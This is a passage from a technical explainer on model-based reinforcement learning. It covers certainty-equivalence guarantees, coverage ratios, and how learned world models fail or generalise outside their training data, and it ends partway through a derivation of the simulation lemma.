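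A Bayesian planner would instead start with a prior, a probability distribution over models that expresses beliefs held before seeing data. The choice of prior matters a great deal when there is little data. If the prior treats every arrival chance from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, three arrivals in three trips give the short route an expected chance of 0.80. A sceptical prior, equivalent to having already seen one arrival and nine failures, gives 0.31. For the long route, with a hundred trips, the same priors give 0.79 and 0.74. Maximum likelihood avoids this choice where there are data, but the default that software puts in an empty cell acts much like a prior.

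For a neural network, the prior would have to cover millions of weights about which nobody has clear beliefs. The posterior is then

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'},$$

and the integral runs over every possible setting of the weights. Even a Gaussian approximation is too large to store in full. For the 250-million-parameter dynamics model that Hansen and Wang trained, its covariance matrix would have about $3\times10^{16}$ distinct entries. Maximum likelihood skips the integral because it only needs to find a good setting of the weights.

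Planning with a posterior is harder still, because each trip changes what the agent believes as well as where it is. The Bayesian planner in the 1996 survey therefore computes a value for every possible record of successes and failures. Three routes and up to 20 trips allow 230,230 records, and ten routes and up to 100 trips allow about $3\times10^{22}$. A certainty-equivalent planner for the larger problem compares ten numbers. Approximations such as training several networks instead of one need less computation than the full Bayesian calculation, but they still multiply the computation needed for training.

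### When every action has equal data

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, asked how much data a certainty-equivalent planner needs. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair it asks about. It draws $N$ samples for every pair, sets the transition probabilities to the observed frequencies, and runs any accurate planner on the result. There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible from every state, apart from any error made by the planner itself, if

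$$N \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\gamma\,\log\!\big(c\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/((1-\gamma)\delta)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\gamma \ge 1/2$ and $\epsilon \le 1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$.

For $\epsilon$ up to 1, this is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee the same accuracy on every such problem with substantially fewer samples. A planner that tracked its uncertainty could do better on particular problems but could not improve much on this worst-case guarantee.

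The result holds even when the data are too few to estimate the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to any of 10,000 states with equal probability and the learner has 1,000 samples. The fitted distribution gives zero probability to at least 9,000 of those states, so its total variation distance from the truth is at least 0.9. But the planner only needs the average value of the next state. If values lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average is at most 0.016. Hardt and Recht make the same point with a bound on the loss from planning in a fitted model $\hat P$:

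$$V^\star(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V^\star]\Big|.$$

Here $V^\star$ is the value function of the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that has the highest value in the fitted model. A standard bound on sample averages turns this into a simple guarantee, but the number of samples it requires grows too quickly with the horizon. At an effective horizon of 20, it requires about 8,000 times as many samples as the optimal rate, ignoring constants. A sharper proof has to account for the planner using the same samples to choose its policy and to evaluate it. Agarwal and colleagues do this by replacing one state at a time with an absorbing state of fixed value, so that the values of the other states no longer depend on samples from the replaced state.

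*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) explains the method's efficiency in a different way. Choosing one recorded outcome for every state-action pair at every time step produces a deterministic "world". In the widget shop, ten outcomes for each of 18 pairs over 20 days give $10^{360}$ worlds. A policy's value in the fitted model is its average value across all of them, so planning with one estimate already averages over many possible futures. However, those futures all come from the same recorded outcomes, so the average does not show how different the model might have been with other data.

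Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues note that the earlier theorem gives the optimal rate for only some values of $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues extended that rate to every value in 2023, but only by adding randomness to the rewards or to the choice of actions, so their method is no longer pure certainty equivalence. The 2025 paper's own bound covers every value of $\epsilon$ without the added randomness and matches the best possible rate when $\delta$ is very small. All of these results assume the same number of samples for every pair, but the shop's ledger has 400 records of one situation and two of another.

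### Small errors in linear control

In the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the state follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is random noise. The cost is quadratic in the states and actions, and the best policy is a linear rule $u_t = Kx_t$. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) compare two controllers when the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are each within $\epsilon$ of the truth. The "nominal" controller ignores this error, while a robust controller by Dean and colleagues allows for it. The bound on excess cost is proportional to $\epsilon$ for the robust controller and $\epsilon^2$ for the nominal one.

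The square comes from a Taylor expansion of the cost $J$ around the best rule $K^\star$. For a system with one state and one action,

$$J(\hat K) - J(K^\star) \approx J'(K^\star)\,(\hat K - K^\star) + \tfrac12 J''(K^\star)\,(\hat K - K^\star)^2.$$

The slope $J'(K^\star)$ is zero, since otherwise a small change to the rule in one direction would reduce the cost and $K^\star$ would not be the best. This leaves only the squared term. For small errors, $\hat K - K^\star$ is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, so the excess cost is at most proportional to $\epsilon^2$.

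Suppose a robot is following a line and its sideways offset evolves as $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t + w_t$. The goal is to minimize the average squared offset, with no penalty on steering (the theorem requires one). The best rule is $u = -ax$. If the robot estimates $a$ as $\hat a$, it uses $u = -\hat a x$, and the offset follows $x_{t+1} = (a-\hat a)x_t + w_t$. The average squared offset is then $1/(1-(a-\hat a)^2)$ times the minimum.

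| Error in $\hat a$ | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 426% |
| 1 or more | unbounded |

Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the excess cost, but past a certain point the robot loses the line. In general, Mania and colleagues say that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller $\epsilon$ for the nominal controller than for the robust one. Their bound for the nominal controller also contains far larger constants. It grows with the fifteenth power of a measure of the system's size, while the robust controller's bound grows with the second power. Because these are upper limits, they do not prove that one controller performs better than the other on a given system, but Dean and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

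Additional data help the nominal controller more than the robust one. The estimation error typically falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so a hundred times as much data divides the robust controller's bound by 10 and the nominal controller's by 100. Bisoffi, De Persis and Tesi (2021) show in *Data-driven control via Petersen's lemma* that if the disturbances have bounded energy and the data are varied enough, the linear models consistent with the data form an ellipsoid centred on the least-squares estimate. When there is little noise, the ellipsoid is small and a controller designed for its centre can be expected to work for the other models in it. Guaranteeing stability under heavy noise generally requires designing for the whole ellipsoid.

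How small the error must be depends on the system. Hardt and Recht describe a system whose state is two numbers. At each step, the second number moves into the first position and the controller supplies a new second number. The goal is to minimize the squared difference between the two, so the best policy is to keep repeating the second number. If the actuator is 1% stronger than the model assumes, the second number grows by 1% a step, or about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. An actuator that is stronger than modeled by any amount makes the system unstable. The theorem by Mania and colleagues excludes this case because it requires the objective to penalize the size of the state in every direction. Hardt and Recht also construct a system with a noisy sensor in which improving the sensor makes the controller more sensitive to errors in the model.

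Hardt and Recht expect similar quadratic behaviour in other problems with continuous states if the cost function is twice differentiable. When the robot chooses between routes, however, a small error can change its choice, and the worst-case loss is proportional to the error. If two estimated arrival chances are each off by 0.05, the robot can pick a route whose true chance of arrival is up to 0.10 lower than the other's.

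### Planning over models near the best fit

The 2024 analysis of maximum likelihood by Wang, Zhou and colleagues covers much broader classes of models, but its planner uses every candidate whose log-likelihood is within $\beta$ of the maximum, not just the best-fitting model. For the delivery robot, $\beta = 2$ gives ranges close to conventional 95% confidence intervals for well-sampled routes.

| Route | Arrivals | Point estimate | Chances within $\beta = 2$ |
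|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Short | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Third | no trips | 0.50 (default) | 0 to 1 |

Certainty equivalence chooses the short route. A pessimistic planner, which suits a fixed dataset, compares the lower ends of the ranges and chooses the long route. An optimistic planner, which suits online learning, compares the upper ends and ranks the short route and the untried one equally. The theorem requires a threshold much larger than 2. For a fixed dataset, the threshold is $\beta = 4\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)$, or about 74 with a million candidates and $\delta = 0.01$.

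With $K$ recorded trajectories, the return of the pessimistic planner's policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of that of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C\,\mathrm{Var}\,\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{K}} + \frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{K}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the comparison policy's total reward, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the situations that policy visits. The true model must be among the candidates, the transition probabilities must not change over time, and the total reward of a trajectory must lie between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the length of the task does not appear in the bound. Ignoring constants, if $C\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)$ is 100 and there are 10,000 trajectories, the bound's two terms add up to 0.06 when the variance is 0.25 and to 0.01 when the total reward is certain.

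Wang, Zhou and colleagues' proof uses the fact that two similar distributions must have nearly equal means if one of them has a small variance. The variances at each step add up to roughly the variance of the total reward, which is at most 1 however long the task is. A simpler proof would add up the distance between the true and fitted distributions at every step, so its bound would grow with the length of the task.

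The online version has a similar bound on regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. The bound depends on task length only through logarithms. It uses the eluder dimension instead of coverage, which is roughly the length of the longest series of state-action pairs in which each pair can still reveal an error that the earlier pairs did not. For a tabular model, the eluder dimension is at most the total number of state-action pairs.

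These guarantees apply to planners that search the whole set of near-best models, so they don't support relying on a single point estimate. The search can also be difficult. Mania and colleagues noted in 2019 that optimistic planning required repeatedly solving a problem with no known efficient algorithm, even in linear-quadratic control.

### What online learning corrects

An agent that keeps collecting data can correct some, but not all, errors in a point estimate without searching over models. Suppose the short route's true chance of arrival is 0.60 but the robot estimates it at 1.00. The robot takes that route repeatedly, and the failures soon bring its estimate below the long route's 0.80, so it switches to the long route.

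Suppose the short route is the better one, with a true chance of 0.90 against 0.78 for the long route. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the first three trips on the short route fails. Its estimate would then be at most 0.67, and a robot that always takes the route with the highest estimate would almost certainly never try it again. Further trips on the long route would make that route's estimate more accurate but would not change the short route's estimate. The robot would average 0.12 fewer arrivals per trip indefinitely. It would also almost certainly never try the third route if the software's default estimate is 0.50, however good that route is.

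One remedy is to try every option a fixed number of times before committing to one. If two options differ by $\Delta$ in average reward and the agent tries each $m$ times, Hardt and Recht bound the chance of committing to the worse one by $e^{-m\Delta^2/4}$. For a gap of 0.12 and 1,000 trials of each, the bound is about 3%. An optimistic agent chooses its trials better. It acts on the most favourable model still consistent with the data, and either receives the high reward predicted or collects evidence against the model.

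Deliberate exploration is not always necessary. Hardt and Recht discuss websites that choose content for each visitor using a fitted prediction of the visitor's response. Always choosing the option with the highest predicted response can fail badly in the worst case. But when rewards are a linear function of the visitor's features, even slight random variation in those features prevents this, because the program chooses different options for different visitors and so collects varied data.

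In linear-quadratic control, a little random noise added to each action provides the variation. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, it costs about $T\sigma^2$ over $T$ steps and reduces the estimation error to about $1/(\sigma\sqrt T)$. The nominal controller's loss depends on the square of that error, so its total regret is roughly

$$T\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2},$$

which is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt T$ and then grows as $\sqrt T$. The corresponding calculation for the robust controller, with its linear bound, gives $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps these are about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The nominal controller needs less exploration because small errors cost it so little.

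According to Wang, Zhou and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell showed in 2012 that fitting a model to both a fixed dataset and fresh online data gives good guarantees without optimism or pessimism. The online data correct the model in the states the current policy visits, and the fixed dataset can cover good choices that the policy has not been making.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

The theorems cover different problems, but each assumes suitable data and a suitable class of models.

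| Result | Data | Model class |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Equal samples for every state-action pair | A table that can represent any transition probabilities |
| Mania and colleagues | Enough to make the error small for the system in question | Linear dynamics |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues, fixed dataset | Good coverage of the comparison policy | Contains the true model |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues, online | New data collected by an optimistic planner | Contains the true model and has a small eluder dimension |

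A larger class of models is more likely to contain the true model, but it usually takes more data to reach the same accuracy. Designers can compare classes by testing the fitted models on records held out from training, which also measures the average error, but only over situations that the records contain. If the owner of the widget shop sets aside a tenth of the ledger for testing, that tenth will probably contain no orders of four placed when three widgets were left, so a model could pass the test even if it were badly wrong about those orders.

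## Why the estimate can be wrong outside its training data

The log-likelihood of a model is a sum over recorded transitions. A situation that never occurred in the records adds nothing to the sum, so any change to the model's prediction for that situation leaves the log-likelihood the same. Two models can therefore both have the highest likelihood and make different predictions for every situation missing from the records.

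### Different models with the same likelihood

Suppose a vehicle drives along a straight track that ends at a wall 100 metres from the start. Each second it advances $v$ metres, and the driver can set $v$ to anything up to 10. In all the recorded drives, the vehicle stayed within the first 60 metres. Here are three candidate models for its next position.

| Model | Next position | From 40 m at full speed | From 95 m at full speed |
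|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | $x+v$ | 50 m | 105 m |
| Wall at 100 m | $\min(x+v,\,100)$ | 50 m | 100 m |
| Steep slope after 60 m | $x+v$ before 60 m, $x+2v$ after | 50 m | 115 m |

All three rules fit the records perfectly. Another thousand drives on the same stretch would change their log-likelihoods by the same amount, so they would still be tied. If the designer then chooses the simplest rule, "position plus velocity", the model predicts that the vehicle will pass through the wall. A planner using this model to find the fastest way to a point 120 metres from the start would return a 12-second drive straight ahead.

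In statistical terms, the data do not identify the model for state-action pairs outside the dataset. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) defines the maximum-likelihood model uniquely from the recorded frequencies for pairs in the dataset and leaves it undefined for all others.

Training data can include a state and an action separately but never together. For example, the widget shop's owner orders four widgets when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. The ledger therefore includes five stock levels and two order sizes, but only five of their ten combinations.

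Sometimes the records even fail to show that actions matter. Suppose drivers do enter the last 40 metres of the track but always brake there. A model can fit these records by learning that braking slows the vehicle, or by learning that vehicles slow down near the wall whatever the driver does. In general, if the behaviour policy $\pi$ chose the recorded actions, the next states follow

$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

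When $\pi$ always takes the same action in a given state, a model that ignores the action and predicts $P^\pi$ has the same likelihood as the true model.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) found signs of this in trained world models. In Push-T, a standard task, a simulated agent pushes a block to a target position, so when the agent is far from the block, expert recordings mostly show it moving toward the block. The models did badly on Avoid-T, which has the same physics but requires the agent to stay away from the block, even though this needs only ordinary movement in two dimensions. Changing the action supplied to a Push-T model also had less effect on its predictions in regions where the experts had behaved predictably.

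Avoid-T is one of eight such variants built from four common tasks. Nam and colleagues checked that each part of the state, and each action, stayed within the range of the training data, so only the combinations were unusual. Five image-based world models of different designs failed broadly, as did three predictors that received the true state instead of images, so poor image processing cannot fully explain the failures.

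One remedy is to record what other actions would have done. *OpenWAM* (2026), a framework for robot world models, restarts a simulator from states that matter for the task and tries alternative actions from each. This requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state.

### What a network predicts where it has no data

A table has an empty cell for a pair that nobody has tried, but a neural network returns a prediction for any input. Suppose the vehicle has a bumper sensor $b$ that reads 1 when it touches something and 0 otherwise. The designer fits

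$$\hat x' = x + v + w\,b$$

by gradient descent on the squared error. For each record, the gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}(x'-\hat x')^2 = -2\,(x'-\hat x')\,b.$$

The vehicle never touched anything in the recorded drives, so $b$ is always 0. The gradient with respect to $w$ is therefore also 0, and training leaves $w$ at its random starting value. If that value is 0.3, the model predicts that touching the wall pushes the vehicle 30 centimetres forward; if it is −0.5, the model predicts that the vehicle bounces back half a metre. Many designers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. That would bring $w$ to 0, and the model would predict that contact has no effect.

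The network's architecture also affects its predictions outside the training data. A network of rectified linear units computes a piecewise linear function, so its predictions far enough from the data continue in a straight line, possibly through the wall. The output of a tanh network that predicts the next position directly has to level off, so it predicts that the vehicle comes to rest at a point that depends on the weights and may be far from the wall.

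Separately trained networks can agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. Ni and colleagues show this with a choice between two slot machines. They trained several reward models on plays of only one machine, which pays out half the time. The models made similar predictions for that machine but disagreed roughly ten times as much about the other.

### Missing, scarce and outdated data

A prediction can be poorly supported because nobody has tried the action, because few people have, or because the environment has changed since the data were collected. More data would help differently in each case.

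The training data contains no trips on the delivery robot's third route, so the estimate for that route is a default or an extrapolation. More trips on the other routes would not improve this estimate unless the routes have something in common and the model represents what they share.

The short route's estimate of 1.00 is unreliable because it comes from only three trips, but more trips on the same route would steadily improve it. If the true chance of arrival is 0.80, the typical error falls from about 0.23 after three trips to 0.02 after 300. In a neural network, rare situations also have little influence on training, because the loss adds up all the records and common situations dominate it. In the dataset that Hansen and Wang built for their world model, the 20 tasks with the most video supply 26% of the frames and the 20 with the least supply 0.7%. Ni and colleagues likewise found that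 disagreement among models varied greatly within a dataset and was high for state-action pairs that the behaviour policy had rarely visited.

An agent that keeps learning can collect data where it had none, until it has plenty. The agent in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does this cautiously by learning to stay among state-action pairs where its model is reasonably certain. Each round of new data enlarges that region.

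Outdated data are harder to notice. Suppose the robot made its hundred trips on the long route before a bridge closed, and the chance of arrival has since fallen from 0.80 to 0.40. The estimate looks precise because the record is large, but it describes the route before the closure. If the robot makes another hundred trips and arrives on 40 of them, maximum likelihood pools the old and new records and gives 0.60, which was never the true chance. Discarding the old records would solve the problem if the designer knew when the bridge had closed.

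A model can reduce errors outside its training data by separating what changed from what did not. *DWM* (2026) divides the predicted change in a scene into the effect of the agent's action and the effect of the world, such as gravity. The model was trained at one gravity setting and tested at two others. Its representation of action effects barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 to the original (1 means the same direction), and the paper reports that planning also remained effective. But the designer has to know in advance that such a division makes sense.

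### The coverage ratio

How far can a policy depart from the data before the model's accuracy on the data stops meaning much? Theorists answer with a ratio. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of the data with state $s$ and action $a$, and let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the visitation distribution of policy $\pi$ in the real environment. The coverage ratio is

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}.$$

The concentrability coefficient, as many papers call it, equals 1 if the policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as it appears in the data. It is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data do not contain.

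Let $e(s,a)$ be the model's error at a pair, for example the squared total variation distance from the truth. Multiplying and dividing by $\rho$ gives

$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}\,\rho(s,a)\,e(s,a) \;\le\; C^\pi \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,e(s,a).$$

The average error under the policy is therefore at most $C^\pi$ times the average error on the data. Jiang describes this as the step that extends a maximum-likelihood guarantee to a new policy, and it works only if the ratio is bounded.

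In the delivery robot example, the true chances of arrival are 0.78 on the long route and 0.80 on the short one. The root-mean-square error over the 103 recorded trips is just under 0.04.

| Policy | Coverage ratio | Bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long route | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Always the short route | 34 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Always the third route | infinite | none | unknown |

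The bound is close to the true value for the short route, because that route's three trips account for about three quarters of the squared error over the recorded data.

For policy $\pi$, the maximum-likelihood theorem's limit on the average squared error becomes $2C^\pi\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/n$, so a coverage ratio of $C^\pi$ has the same effect as dividing the number of transitions $n$ by $C^\pi$. With a million candidate models and 10,000 transitions, the root-mean-square limit was 0.06. For a policy with a coverage ratio of 100, it is 0.6, and bringing it back to 0.06 would take a million transitions from the same source.

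A planner that uses its point estimate as if it were exact can choose any policy, so a guarantee for it generally requires a bounded ratio for every policy. Uehara and Sun call this full coverage and consider it a strong assumption. The behaviour policy would have to explore very widely, and such a policy is hard to find in a large environment. Their pessimistic algorithm requires only partial coverage, meaning a bounded ratio for one good policy.

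Uehara and Sun also warn that in continuous spaces the ratio can quickly become too large to be useful. Suppose the positions in the data follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one metre, and the policy's positions follow the same curve shifted by one metre. In the direction of the shift, the ratio of the two densities is 12 at three metres from the data's centre and 90 at five, and it grows without limit. Real policies drift further than this. Plots from *stable-worldmodel*, a 2026 testing platform, compare simulated trajectories with the states in an expert's dataset. The expert's own trajectories remain among those states, while trajectories from the policy part of TD-MPC2, a planning agent, soon leave them. On the Push-T task, two world models also made larger prediction errors on random behaviour than on expert recordings, and larger errors still when the scenes were altered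 as well.

Known structure in the state can greatly reduce the coverage required. If a robot's state consists of ten parts, and each part's next value depends only on its own current value and the action, then the data need to cover the values of each part but not all their combinations. If a policy visits certain values of each part twice as often as they appear in the data, the ratio for each part is only 2, but the ratio over whole states can reach $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A network benefits from this structure only if it learns to treat the parts separately, and the failures on AnyGoal suggest that current world models often do not.

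Linear dynamics help in a different way. Suppose $x' = x + \alpha v + \text{noise}$ with $\alpha$ unknown, and the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres per second. A policy that drives at 4 has an infinite coverage ratio. But every recorded speed carries information about $\alpha$, so Uehara and Sun would compare the average squared speeds instead:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[v^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\rho[v^2]} = \frac{16}{4/3} = 12.$$

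The average squared error in predicted position is 12 times as large under the new policy as on the data, and the designer can reduce this error by recording more drives at low speed. The calculation assumes that the vehicle still follows the linear rule at 4 metres per second. The wall violates this assumption, and slipping wheels would too.

### A world model tested on 210 tasks

Hansen and Wang measured how data coverage affects a large world model. They argue that the model's "hallucinations", plausible-looking predictions that depart from the true dynamics, come mainly from gaps in the data. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. It includes expert behaviour, noisy and random actions, and people playing with a keyboard. They trained a 350-million-parameter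 model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

They describe three types of failure, each tied to a different part of the model.

- Perceptual failures happen before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the tokenizer can reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In action-marginalized failures, the predicted future barely depends on the action. The researchers detect these by shuffling the actions among examples and checking whether the prediction error rises by less than 10%.
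- In scene-diverging failures, a rollout contains impossible events. In Pong, for instance, the ball can jump back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that need no extra training. The first is how much a predicted frame changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction changes between the last steps of noise removal. The third is the spread among next frames generated from several random seeds, though some of that spread would be correct in an environment with real randomness. Because fast-moving scenes inflate all three signals, Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion in the scene.

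On 9,000 held-out video sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the model's rollouts, so higher signal values went with worse predictions. The signals also separated tasks on which the model failed from those on which it didn't. A standard score for this is the chance that a failing task gets a higher value than a working one, with 0.5 for guessing. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 at detecting ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 at detecting diverging scenes. But the amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for diverging scenes, so the signals added little there.

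The number of training frames per task scored only 0.60 and 0.53, but frame counts are a poor measure of coverage. A thousand frames of a swinging pendulum look much alike, while a thousand frames of a dungeon game may show a thousand different situations. Distance to the nearest training examples measures coverage more directly, and it scored 0.81 and 0.73. The low scores for frame counts therefore don't rule out a lack of data as the cause of failures.

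Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Hansen and Wang trained the model further, sampling every task equally often instead of every frame. This gave more weight to tasks with little data. Averaged over the 200 training tasks, rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels and the model became more sensitive to actions. On the ten unseen tasks, for which rebalancing adds no data, the change improved neither image reconstruction nor rollout quality.

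The tokenizer's reconstruction quality was 38.29 decibels on ten familiar tasks and 17.34 on the ten unseen ones. Every ten decibels lost means a tenfold increase in squared error, so the squared error was more than a hundred times larger on the unseen tasks. The typical error rose from about 1% of the full range of pixel brightness to about 14%.

The researchers then used several methods to collect 50 new trajectories for each unseen task, and continued training on them along with ten familiar tasks. In the table, rollout gain compares the model's predictions with repeating the last frame, and task score measures how well a planner using the model performed, from 0 to 1. Random actions score 0.118.

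| New data | Rollout gain (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to trigger the warning signal | 3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | 4.0 | 0.390 |

Every kind of new data made the predictions much more accurate, but the planner scored lower with data from a passive or random agent than with no new data. Hansen and Wang point out that planning depends on accuracy in the narrow set of situations that matter for the goal, which random behaviour may seldom reach. With only three test episodes per task, small differences in score may be due to chance.

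Most of the initial failure was perceptual. When the researchers kept the tokenizer fixed and trained only the dynamics model on the random-action data, the rollout gain stayed at −11.3 decibels. The results also depended on who produced the test recordings. On recordings of human play, the model trained on human play gained 5.6 decibels and the one trained on expert data gained 3.0. On expert recordings, the order reversed, as the coverage ratio would suggest, with the human-play model gaining 2.2 decibels and the expert-data model gaining 2.6.

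Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings hold for models with billions of parameters, or for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of their surroundings. Their experiments also vary the data much more than the architecture, so a different architecture might have performed better with the same gaps in the data.

### When models generalise beyond their data

Models sometimes predict well in situations they were not trained on, but only if they have learned a regularity that holds both inside and outside the training data.

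*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) tests this on simulated economies. All the learned models predicted well under conditions like those in training, with normalised errors between 0.004 and 0.08. After shocks of five standard deviations, the errors of the most flexible sequence models rose to between 3.3 and 3.8, while a simple linear model's errors rose far less. Extra data generated from the correct economic equations could fix this, but building approximately correct structure into the learner did not. The paper used only modest tuning, so better-trained networks might do better. The linear model's advantage also depends on the economy, and in the vehicle example the linear rule is the one that fails to account for the wall.

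Evidence from robot control is more encouraging but less direct. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DOSER, an offline learning method that uses a small neural network to predict where an unfamiliar action would lead. DOSER encourages the action if the predicted state is familiar and at least as valuable as the state the best familiar action leads to, and penalises it otherwise. In tests on a simulated two-legged runner, the researchers replaced the full network, trained for 100,000 steps, with versions saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps. The policies got worse, and on one dataset a poorly trained network was worse than none. The researchers conclude that the full network had learned enough of the runner's physics to predict the effects of moderately unfamiliar actions.

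Wang and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which five networks predicted each outcome, and DOSER rejected an unfamiliar action if the networks disagreed more than they did on 99% of the data. The safeguard filtered out fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement, which the researchers take as further evidence that the predictions were already reliable.

Neither test measured prediction errors on unfamiliar actions. The early versions of the network were probably worse on familiar actions too, which could explain the weaker policies. Agreement among five networks is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they may all make the same mistake. In the same paper's simple navigation task, a five-network ensemble often classified unfamiliar actions as familiar. The results are consistent with smooth physics allowing some extrapolation, but they don't show how much.

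In *From Word to World* (2025), language models that predict the outcomes of actions in text environments also remained accurate when the layout or the types of room changed, perhaps because opening a drawer works the same way in any kitchen. Models with 1.5 billion parameters were enough for the more structured environments. When there are few general rules to learn, a model has to see more of the cases. Accuracy in a simulated web shop levelled off only after about 70,000 training trajectories, and accuracy on a collection of software tools was still improving at 160,000.

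*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) finds that, for models of single Atari games, whether a larger network alone helps depends on the game. When one model learned 26 games together, greater size improved results on every game once the model was large enough to fit its training data. These tests used the same games as the training, so they show that a larger model can make better use of its data, but they don't show that it can predict a game it has never seen.

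Broad training data have a clearer effect, at least on perception. Hansen and Wang compared their tokenizer with four from other groups, trained on datasets several orders of magnitude larger. The best of these scored 36.45 decibels on the familiar tasks and 36.62 on the unseen ones, and none of the four lost more than one decibel. Their own tokenizer, which had lost 21 decibels, recovered to 38.04 on the new tasks after further training that included them. These results only measure how well a tokenizer compresses and redraws images, which is a different problem from predicting what an action will do.

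Broad training helped with that problem in two robot world models, although the evidence is visual rather than numerical. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026) presents A2World, whose sample videos remain coherent in scenes and camera set-ups absent from pretraining and show failed grasps when the actions would cause them. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows a model following action sequences that were not in its fine-tuning data, and attributes this to earlier training on the ManiSkill robot simulator. That earlier training may have included similar movements, so the sequences may not have been outside the model's full training data.

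## How one-step errors change predicted returns

A transition model predicts one step, but a planner compares policies by their returns, which can depend on hundreds of steps. The simulation lemma bounds the error in predicted return in terms of the model's one-step error. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in an analysis of exploration. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) cites it as the justification for fitting models by maximum likelihood.

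### The simulation lemma

Fix a policy $\pi$ and suppose the rewards are known. Let $V^\pi$ be its value function under the true model $P$ and $\hat V^\pi$ its value function under the fitted model $\hat P$. Each satisfies its own Bellman equation. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards:

$$\hat V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(s)=\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V^\pi(s')-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

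Now add and subtract $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\hat V^\pi(s')$ inside the brackets, and write

$$g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\hat V^\pi(s')$$

for the error that a single prediction makes in the expected value of the next state. The brackets then contain $g(s,a)$ plus the average of $\hat V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s')$ over real next states. That second part is the original gap one step later, so the same expansion applies to it, with another factor of $\gamma$. Repeating this forever and collecting the terms gives

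$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,g(s,a),$$

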